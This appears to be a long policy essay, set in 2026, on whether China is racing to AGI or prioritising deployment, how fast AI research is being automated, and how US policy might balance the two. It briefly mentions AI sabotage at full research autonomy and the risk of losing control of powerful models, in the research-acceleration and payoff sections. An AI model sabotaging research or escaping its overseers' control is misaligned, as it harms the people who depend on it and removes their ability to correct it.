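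American readers may be misreading even that half-sentence. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Kyle Chan argues in his newsletter, High Capacity, that the few official texts containing it seem to use it that way. The term appeared once, in passing, in the 2017 development plan. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, promoted it for the first time, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. President Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he told the Politburo two years later that AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications", as Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reported.

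The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that this caution is misleading. In 2020, Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023, the city announced measures to pool computing power, create open training data and explore new paths to AGI, and in 2025 Shanghai started its own AGI programme. The paper contends that Chinese leaders see frontier research and wide deployment as parts of the same strategy, each helping the other.

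The local programmes are good evidence that some officials take general AI seriously. The claim about national policy is weaker because it depends on reading the State Council's promotion of AI agents and foundation models as a commitment to "applied AGI". By that standard, almost any government that encouraged firms to use agents would count as pursuing AGI.

The Beijing institute also has a different idea of AGI from the one common in Silicon Valley. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, doubts that ever-larger language models will produce AGI and thinks a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a related approach in Wuhan, where exposing AI to real-world problems is supposed to help make it more general. For people who think this way, putting AI into factories and city services is itself a way of pursuing AGI, so widespread deployment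 doesn't prove that China has no interest in AGI.

China still shows little sign of a crash programme to build AGI. Transformer notes that the government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI by American methods would require. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing. The verdict, quoted in *Comprehensive up to date resources*, favours the Skeptic, especially on government policy. According to the verdict, there was no "moonshot AGI project" and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, although DeepSeek's rise had strengthened the Believer's case.

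China does have a crash programme for chips. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's drive for a self-sufficient semiconductor industry was "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese companies held almost 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more.

### How many people and firms use AI

People who say China is ahead in deployment often treat this as settled, but surveys disagree. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three:

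| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in the first survey, level in the second and well behind in the third. Because China's population is much larger, even Microsoft's figures imply about 150 million working-age users there, compared with 58 million in the United States.

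Official Chinese figures vary just as much. At a 2026 Beijing conference on AI Plus, an industry ministry official said more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above a certain size had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The national planning commission has put AI's penetration of key industries at over 80 per cent, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. Both figures could be true if an industry counts as penetrated when only some of its firms use AI.

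Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that an institute under China's internet information centre counted more than 700 million generative AI users by mid-2026. That is about half the population, and more than three times the share Microsoft found some months earlier. Growth can explain only part of the difference, so the two figures probably measure different things.

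### What the companies want and can afford

Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that he put AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Executives have reasons to sound ambitious, but Liang's statement seems unlikely to be a sales pitch, because he had refused outside money for years and was telling investors that their profits came second.

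DeepSeek later raised $7.4 billion, the largest private AI financing in Chinese history, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding* had reported that a state-owned AI fund was expected to provide about a seventh of the money. State investment gives officials an interest in DeepSeek, but doesn't by itself mean they share the company's goals. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the funding round himself, which helped him keep control of the company.

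American companies have far more to spend. Chan says Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure, though some of the money pays for data centres that have nothing to do with AGI. Chinese investment is growing quickly from a lower base. The internet centre's institute counted AI deals worth about 250 billion yuan ($38 billion) in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

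Liang told his investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint and that Chinese companies lacked resources more than know-how. Chinese companies have therefore worked hard to get more out of each chip. One method, mixture of experts, uses only part of a model to process each piece of text. Another, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely so they take up less memory. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links this efficiency work to American chip controls, which made computing power in China more expensive and harder to get.

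Chinese companies have reason to build efficient models whether they are pursuing AGI or deployment, so efficiency isn't evidence that they have chosen deployment. A cheaper model is easier to deploy widely, and a laboratory that wants AGI but can't buy enough chips has to do more with the chips it has.

### The armed forces

The new Five-Year Plan prioritises the People's Liberation Army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare. The defence publisher Janes says this means emphasising AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. Like the Pentagon's January strategy, it is mainly a plan to field AI, and none of it requires AGI.

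The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the military. This is compatible with the military purchases of DeepSeek models that Anthropic cites, because anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it without the developer's help. A company's intentions are therefore a poor guide to how the military will use its models.

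China may be able to field new models faster than the United States. The technology executive Alvin Graylin writes in his Asia Society article that approving a model for classified American networks can take more than a year. He cites reports that the planners of the Iran campaign relied on a 20-month-old version of Claude. He thinks Chinese agencies have far fewer delays, partly because the government already reviews models before public release. But passing a review designed for public chatbots is weak evidence that a model will work when an enemy is jamming its communications. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it also has no combat record to compare with Maven's.

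American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 threat assessment that China had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could gain much of that influence by selling cheap AI to other countries, so this judgement doesn't show that it is racing to AGI.

### Robots, open models and productivity

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. In 2024 it had about 2,027,000 in operation, compared with about 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS. Graylin says China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures show that Chinese factories are good at adopting automation, which should help them adopt AI. But China also has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller, and most industrial robots still repeat programmed movements that require no modern AI. Humanoid robots depend on AI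 much more, but there are few of them. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, built just over 5,000 in 2025.

Chinese open-weight models have also spread abroad. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, the Chinese models' share of use rose from less than 2 per cent in 2024 to more than 30 per cent in some weeks of 2026. The Straits Times reports that a standard task costs 2 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. Lindy AI, an American start-up, switched from Claude to DeepSeek and now pays about a tenth as much. The Chinese industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of the country's open models worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

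OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for models, so its figures probably overstate China's share of the whole market. Download counts can also include repeated copies of the same model. China may not get most of the benefit, either. Airbnb, an American company, saves money by running its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, and CSIS points out that some of America's success in adopting AI comes from Chinese models.

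Graylin doubts that the spread of open models was a government strategy. He says Alibaba released Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. The government can still influence these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

None of these figures measures how much more Chinese firms produce because of AI. Official targets could also encourage waste. A January 2026 manufacturing plan, which CSET translated, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents and 500 "typical application scenarios". Local officials could help meet both targets with agents that few factories use. Chinese industrial policy has often increased production without making firms more profitable. Even in electric vehicles, where China has been very successful, CSIS finds that total profits fell by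 a third between 2017 and 2024.

### How American companies promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and three co-authors examined how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One of them summarised the research in Transformer in May 2026. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

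In its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar arguments in the advice from Anthropic and Google. More recently, a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report described in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

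This research is good evidence that companies found the idea of a race useful. It can't show that there is no race, because people with something to gain may still be right. Transformer also accepts that some people who promote the idea sincerely believe it. The strongest evidence against an AGI race is that China has not centralised its computing power and its companies spend far less than American ones.

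Critics of the race may also have allies with their own stake in the debate. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on influence operations from China that targeted American debates about AI. But OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres, which Americans had plenty of reasons to oppose without foreign encouragement.

Even if China isn't racing to AGI now, Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai shortly after the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

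### What the evidence could mean for American policy

#### China prefers deployment

Horowitz and Kahn argue that China is focused on deploying AI rather than racing to AGI, which fits AI Plus and most of the Five-Year Plan. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI adds that deployment suits China's strengths, which include a large industrial base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers. If they are right, the United States should compete mainly on adoption and would gain little from a crash programme to reach AGI first.

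#### China is running several races at once

Chan thinks Chinese companies and officials are competing to make models more efficient, get people to use them, build AI into physical products and replace foreign chips. He would keep controls on the most advanced American chips but put most of the effort into strengthening AI at home. He recommends expanding the power supply faster, supporting American open models and giving university researchers more computing power. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so electricity is one area where the United States is clearly behind.

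This interpretation explains the most evidence, including the chip programme and the companies' interest in AGI. But it describes what China is doing now, and officials who care about factories might change their priorities quickly if they came to believe AGI was near.

#### China would race if it had the chips

Liang's complaint about computing power supports this possibility, at least for DeepSeek. If the same is true of the government, export controls may be preventing a race, and selling China more chips could start one.

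China's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip are evidence against the view that it is sprinting to AGI. When Washington allowed sales of the chip, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy it and kept many of the chips out. Graylin says this slowed Chinese laboratories. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get. The restrictions are weaker evidence against a long-term ambition to build AGI, because Beijing might accept slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers if it expected the contest to last ten years or more.

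#### Outsiders can't tell

Public documents may not show what Chinese leaders say in private, and anyone running a secret AGI project would try to avoid leaving public evidence. This uncertainty is a good reason to spend more on intelligence and keep talking to Chinese officials. Aschenbrenner treated it as a reason to race, because he thought the stakes were too high to risk being wrong. But the United States could also be wrong to assume that China is racing, and could then prompt China to start.

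As of late 2026, the public evidence best supports a mixture of the first two interpretations. The government is mainly trying to spread AI and make its own chips, while a few companies pursue AGI with much less money than their American competitors.

### Signs of a change of course

Several developments would suggest that China had started a race to AGI:

- **Concentrated computing power.** The government might take the best chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and give them to one or two laboratories. It might also suddenly let in every advanced chip that foreign suppliers were allowed to sell.
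- **A budget and a deadline.** A national plan might name a ministry responsible for AGI, give it money and set a date. This would mean much more than another call to explore pathways.
- **Less concern for customers.** State money might pay for huge training clusters that served no commercial users. DeepSeek's plan to build its own clusters wouldn't be enough, since a company selling AI services needs them too.
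- **Secrecy.** The leading laboratories might all stop releasing their best models and publishing their methods.

There may already be an early sign of secrecy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, mentions reports that Beijing was considering limiting exports of China's most advanced models. The heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no government pressure to close their models. Restrictions could have other motives, such as keeping criminals from using models that are good at hacking, or helping companies earn more from their work. They would be much stronger evidence of a race if the government also began moving chips from commercial services to a few closed laboratories.

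## How close AGI is, and whether pursuing it takes resources from deployment

Chinese officials might put AGI ahead of factories if they believed it was near, and American officials also have to judge whether it is. Advocates of deployment, including Horowitz and Kahn, made much of their case in 2025, when they assumed that AGI was not imminent. AI has since advanced faster than most people predicted.

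### Forecasts that were too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

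| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi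 Mowshowitz mentions a November proof by Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results undermine the claim that models only rearrange answers people have already found. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights, and had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. But the results don't show that AI can do everything else equally well. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and its developers can use a computer to tell which ones worked, but nobody can check a plan for defending Taiwan that way.

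Todd's comparison favours the areas where AI is strongest, because benchmark scores and revenue are easy to forecast and quick to measure. The sceptics did well on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### How much AI research AI now does

Figures from the laboratories are more relevant than test scores for judging whether an intelligence explosion is near. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of failure, the October rate for longer tasks would have been about 21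 per cent, not 35. Length alone was therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect.

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

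Infobae also reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said his own idea only started working well after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with all their main ideas. This is a small change, and researchers may misremember who thought of what, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on AI taking over the work of coming up with ideas.

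Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, uses a different measure, in which the company's own models rated records of its research on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, the level that is roughly Hendrycks and Khoja's threshold for sabotage.

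METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At 1.9 times, a year of research takes a little over six months. If AI did part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, AI would have to do about 47 per cent of the work to reach that speed, and 90 per cent to reach the tenfold speed that Aschenbrenner assumed. The acceleration he predicted has started, but it is still far below tenfold.

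### Where the models still fall short

Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions tested whether agents could complete a whole research project. They gave agents the central question from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and a $3,000 budget each. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a human submission. The agents' two main papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments on their own, but they kept pursuing ideas that weren't working, and each spent less than half its budget.

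Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Epoch AI ran a broader test with newer models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the work as they would a colleague's. The best models scored 65 per cent on average in October. In November Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

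Epoch is a small research group, and its tasks don't represent a whole economy. Its test is still useful to governments, because most government work is also judged on the finished product. A report that is two-thirds right may save its author several hours, but someone who knows the subject has to find and fix the other third. Models can therefore help nearly everyone without being able to replace many people.

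This also explains why well-informed people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. Given a single instruction to turn a small keyboard with lights into a games console, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control the device and wrote six games. When he told it to start a business, it examined 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, with important gaps within many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and most of what people do with one another, so it is much less demanding than definitions that cover whole jobs.

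### What counts as near

Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many laboratory leaders expect. Croxton says in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts think it could come as soon as 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its goal of an "automated research intern" in September and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Company targets are weak evidence of what will happen, but Todd's results suggest that outsiders shouldn't discount them by much.

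For a government, whether AGI is near also depends on how long its plans take to carry out. Maven took nine years to become a permanent programme, so if AGI arrived in 2031, a similar programme begun today would still be unfinished. For an agency that could install a model and train its staff in six months, 2031 would not be near.

AI progress in 2026 badly weakens three premises behind the case for deployment. The first is that current methods were close to their limits, as most respondents to a survey that Schmidt and Xu cited seemed to believe. The second is that pursuing AGI would waste money because it would probably fail. The third is that existing models could already supply most of the benefits people expect from AGI, but models from 2025 could not have produced this year's results in mathematics or found as many software flaws as this year's models have.

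The argument that institutions slow the adoption of AI still holds. Models improved faster than the forecasters expected, yet GDP and employment did not respond much, as people who stress the slow spread of technology would predict. Someone still has to authorize a new model before it can connect old databases to targeting software. Rapid progress also makes skill at deployment more valuable, because an agency that takes two years to approve a model loses much more when models change as much as they have since 2024 than when they barely change.

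Progress towards AGI also doesn't show whether the first country to reach it could keep its advantage. Someone could accept every figure above and still expect rivals to catch up within a year.

### Compute

Pursuing AGI and deploying existing AI compete most directly for chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the company's list prices, a rate of about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. The purpose of this use was to develop the next models, though it might count as deployment because it ran on existing ones. When chips are scarce, the company can't sell the computing time its research agents use to customers such as hospitals.

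This competition could intensify, because a laboratory full of automated researchers would use as many chips as it could get. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI identifies compute as a bottleneck that may matter more as others disappear. When the company asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent. When it asked separately about their team's staff, the median was 40 per cent.

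Training can also free chips for other uses. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, which uses 9 million chip-days. Its customers' work currently takes 200,000 chips, and the new model can do the same work with half as many. The 100,000 chips this frees would make up for the chip-days used in training after 90 days. If the new model saved only 10 per cent, that would take 450 days, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Customers often use more AI when it gets cheaper, so the saved chips may go to new work.

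The trade-off is harsher for countries with fewer chips. American companies have most of the world's AI computing power and can train new models while serving hundreds of millions of people. A Chinese company that takes chips for a large training run may have to turn customers away, and a European government might have to use most of its public computing capacity for one attempt at a competitive model. The American armed forces are less affected, because they need only a small part of the country's computing power and can pay for priority.

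### Skilled people

Frontier laboratories compete fiercely for a small group of researchers who know how to train large models. Deployment mostly needs engineers who can connect a model to a depot's records, along with managers and trainers who know how the depot works. Few of these people would otherwise design new AI, so paying a researcher $100 million does little to reduce the supply of engineers for deployment.

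The overlap is greater in security and testing. Governments need people who can find out when a model fails so they can deploy AI safely, and laboratories need the same people to keep control of stronger models. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because existing staff moved into it. The national security officials surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology were already worried that the government couldn't test AI independently. If laboratories hire more testers, the shortage in government could get worse unless laboratories and the government share their results.

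AI may ease some of these shortages by doing more routine engineering, but people still need to check its output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Public money and attention

Washington has no national AGI programme, so very little federal money that could have paid for deployment goes to AGI. The Pentagon has also had trouble spending the money it has. Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that the department was mostly still experimenting with AI, even in proven forms, in a piece for *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. Congress had already voted billions of dollars for the department's AI priorities, and he thought the department's leaders needed "to get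 out of their own way" and spend it. The Iran war soon showed that Maven, at least, was well past the experimental stage. But if money is already available, cancelling plans for AGI would not speed up deployment.

A crash programme on the scale that Ball feared would change this, because it would compete with everything else in the defence budget.

Senior officials have limited attention too. The deputy secretary of defence, who helps lead the AI Futures Steering Committee, is also one of the few people who can make the armed services share data. Quarterly meetings about AGI take little of the deputy secretary's time, but supervising a national project would take far more.

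Officials' public statements can matter more than their spending. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the government, discuss this in a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, reposted by Kritik Bakış. When officials call leadership in AI a national priority, companies expect favourable rules and investors take bigger risks. Sullivan and Feldman say many leading American laboratories are pouring resources into enormous training runs rather than safe deployment or wide use. A president who talked mainly about using AI in hospitals and factories might shift some of that private money without spending public funds.

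Some conflicts between pursuing AGI and deploying existing AI are about rules, so more money would not resolve them. Protecting a lead in AGI calls for secrecy and tight export controls, which conflict with selling chips and sharing models to spread American AI abroad. The government changed its chip policy twice in 2026 partly because it wanted both to protect the lead and to spread American AI.

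### How each aim helps the other

Companies use revenue from today's models to develop the next ones, so an agency that buys Claude or GPT to handle paperwork helps pay for the pursuit of AGI, even if its managers have no interest in AGI. This suits a government that wants both AGI and wide deployment, but one that wants to use AI widely while slowing the development of more advanced models would have to limit what companies do with the revenue.

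Developers also learn where their models fail when people use them. In Sytsma's simulations, this feedback is one of the main ways a leading economy could pull further ahead. But a company learns from a military customer only if it can see what went wrong, and classified networks make that difficult.

Frontier research gives armies and companies better models to deploy, provided labs release them. METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic concerns a model the company had not released, although Mowshowitz thinks the model is reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. If labs withhold their strongest models for safety or to speed up their own research, the country could get closer to AGI without giving its soldiers and nurses anything new to use.

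### Plans that pursue both

Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a much weaker position in the other four races they describe. They propose different measures for each:

- **Innovation.** Laboratories need chips, data, talent and power, as well as better security and strict export controls to protect their lead.
- **National security.** Agencies should work with companies to develop tools for cybersecurity and biodefence, and should watch for breakthroughs abroad.
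- **The economy.** Tax credits and grants would bring AI and robots into manufacturing, logistics and energy, with retraining for displaced workers.
- **Global infrastructure.** Public finance would help American companies build data centres and offer cloud services in poorer countries, where China offers cheaper systems.
- **The race to the bottom.** Governments should rehearse for disasters and share information about AI incidents, so that competition doesn't lead everyone to neglect safety.

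In a later Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl objects to treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, and doubts that either country can achieve true dominance. In the collection by McGuire and colleagues, Jessica Brandt compares the competition to a decathlon.

These comparisons are a useful corrective to the idea that only AGI matters, but they are less help to a budget official who can afford only three of the five programmes. A decathlon has set rules for scoring each event, whereas nobody has worked out how much progress towards AGI is worth the same as a 10 per cent rise in the number of factories using AI.

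Sullivan and Feldman offer a way to set priorities. They ask whether AI will become superintelligent or remain limited and uneven, whether it will be hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds:

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | What the United States would mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
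| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Try to reach the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Advance at a more measured pace and manage its lead |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen its defences, or hold back at some risk |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund steady research and push adoption |
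| 6 | No | Hard | No | Entrench its lead and spread the benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Develop AI and spread it faster than China |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the usual choice abroad |

Officials would identify the world they think most likely, then check how badly each policy would do in the others, especially the most dangerous ones. They would prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds of each world had changed.

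Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and China's government is mainly trying to spread AI. That suggests world 4 if superintelligence is coming and world 8 if it isn't. Getting trusted American systems into use abroad helps in both worlds, and a new Manhattan Project is not the obvious choice in either. Better security at laboratories would matter most in world 1 but has little downside if that world never arrives. The classification can change quickly, though. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, which could leave a government that planned only for world 4 in world 3.

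### The cost of accidents

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, thinks both sides pay too little attention to what goes wrong after AI is in use. His paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, closely connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. In a survey Jackson cites of companies already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

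He therefore wants countries to judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the first country to adopt a powerful AI gains 10 a year but loses 4 to accidents. A second country starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 1 because it has backup systems and well-trained staff. The first nets 6 a year and the second nets 9. Six years after the first country starts, they are level at 36, and after ten years the second leads by 72 to 60.

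The example works because the follower can get equally good AI and the leader can't use its lead to stop it. Jackson limits his argument to futures between abundance and catastrophe, where both conditions are more plausible. He also points out that accidents can spread from one country or company to another, so a careful country may still be harmed by a careless rival's mistakes. His proposals would be worth adopting under almost any policy, but a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on getting to AGI.

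### Choosing when nobody knows the date

A simple calculation shows why a mixed policy can be attractive. Let *p* be the chance that AGI is near, meaning it will arrive before a large deployment programme could produce benefits. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country choosing the policy.

| Policy | AGI is near | AGI is not near |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 3 |
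| Deploy | 4 | 8 |
| Mix | 8 | 7 |

On average, racing is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 7*p*. Deploying is worth 8 − 4*p*, and the mix is worth 7 + *p*. The mix beats deploying when *p* is above 0.2, and beats racing when *p* is below about 0.67. At *p* = 0.5, racing is worth 6.5, deploying 6 and the mix 7.5. Two ministers who put the chance at 30 and 60 per cent could therefore both choose the mix.

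The mix's high scores in the table depend partly on the two aims not competing much. If a government split its resources evenly and got exactly half the benefit of each policy, the mix would score 7 if AGI were near and 5.5 if it weren't, and would never beat the better of the other two policies. Scores of 8 and 7 require that the first half of the money does more good than the second, or that progress in one aim helps the other. This is plausible for the United States, which has many chips and large private investment. A smaller country might end up with a laboratory and a deployment programme that are both too small to be useful.

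If the risk of losing control cuts the payoff of racing to a nearby AGI from 10 to 2, racing is worth 3 − *p*. That is never more than 3, so racing is never the best choice. Even a cut to 8 would keep racing from beating the mix at any value of *p*. If losing control were worth 0, a 20 per cent chance of it would reduce the payoff from 10 to 8, and an 80 per cent chance would reduce it to 2. If losing control were worth −30, a 20 per cent chance would reduce the payoff to 2.

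That danger would also affect the mix, which involves building more powerful AI too. If the mix's payoff when AGI is near fell from 8 to 5, it would beat deploying only when *p* was above one half. If the payoff fell to 4 or less, deploying would be at least as good at every value of *p*. A mixed policy is therefore safer than a race only if the slower pace is used for safety. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

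The calculation leaves out what a rival might do. If China responded to an American race by starting its own, the payoffs of racing would fall, and they would fall further if China could steal the results. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although governments can change it by funding research or slowing it down. A single average does not show who gains and who loses, and a cautious government might reject a policy with a small chance of catastrophe even if it had the highest average payoff.

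It also assumes the government chooses only once. In reality, a government can revise its policy each year as it learns how much research AI is doing, and some choices are easier to reverse than others. It can cancel an order for data centres or move staff to another programme, but it can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, or easily persuade a rival to abandon a race that the government helped to start.
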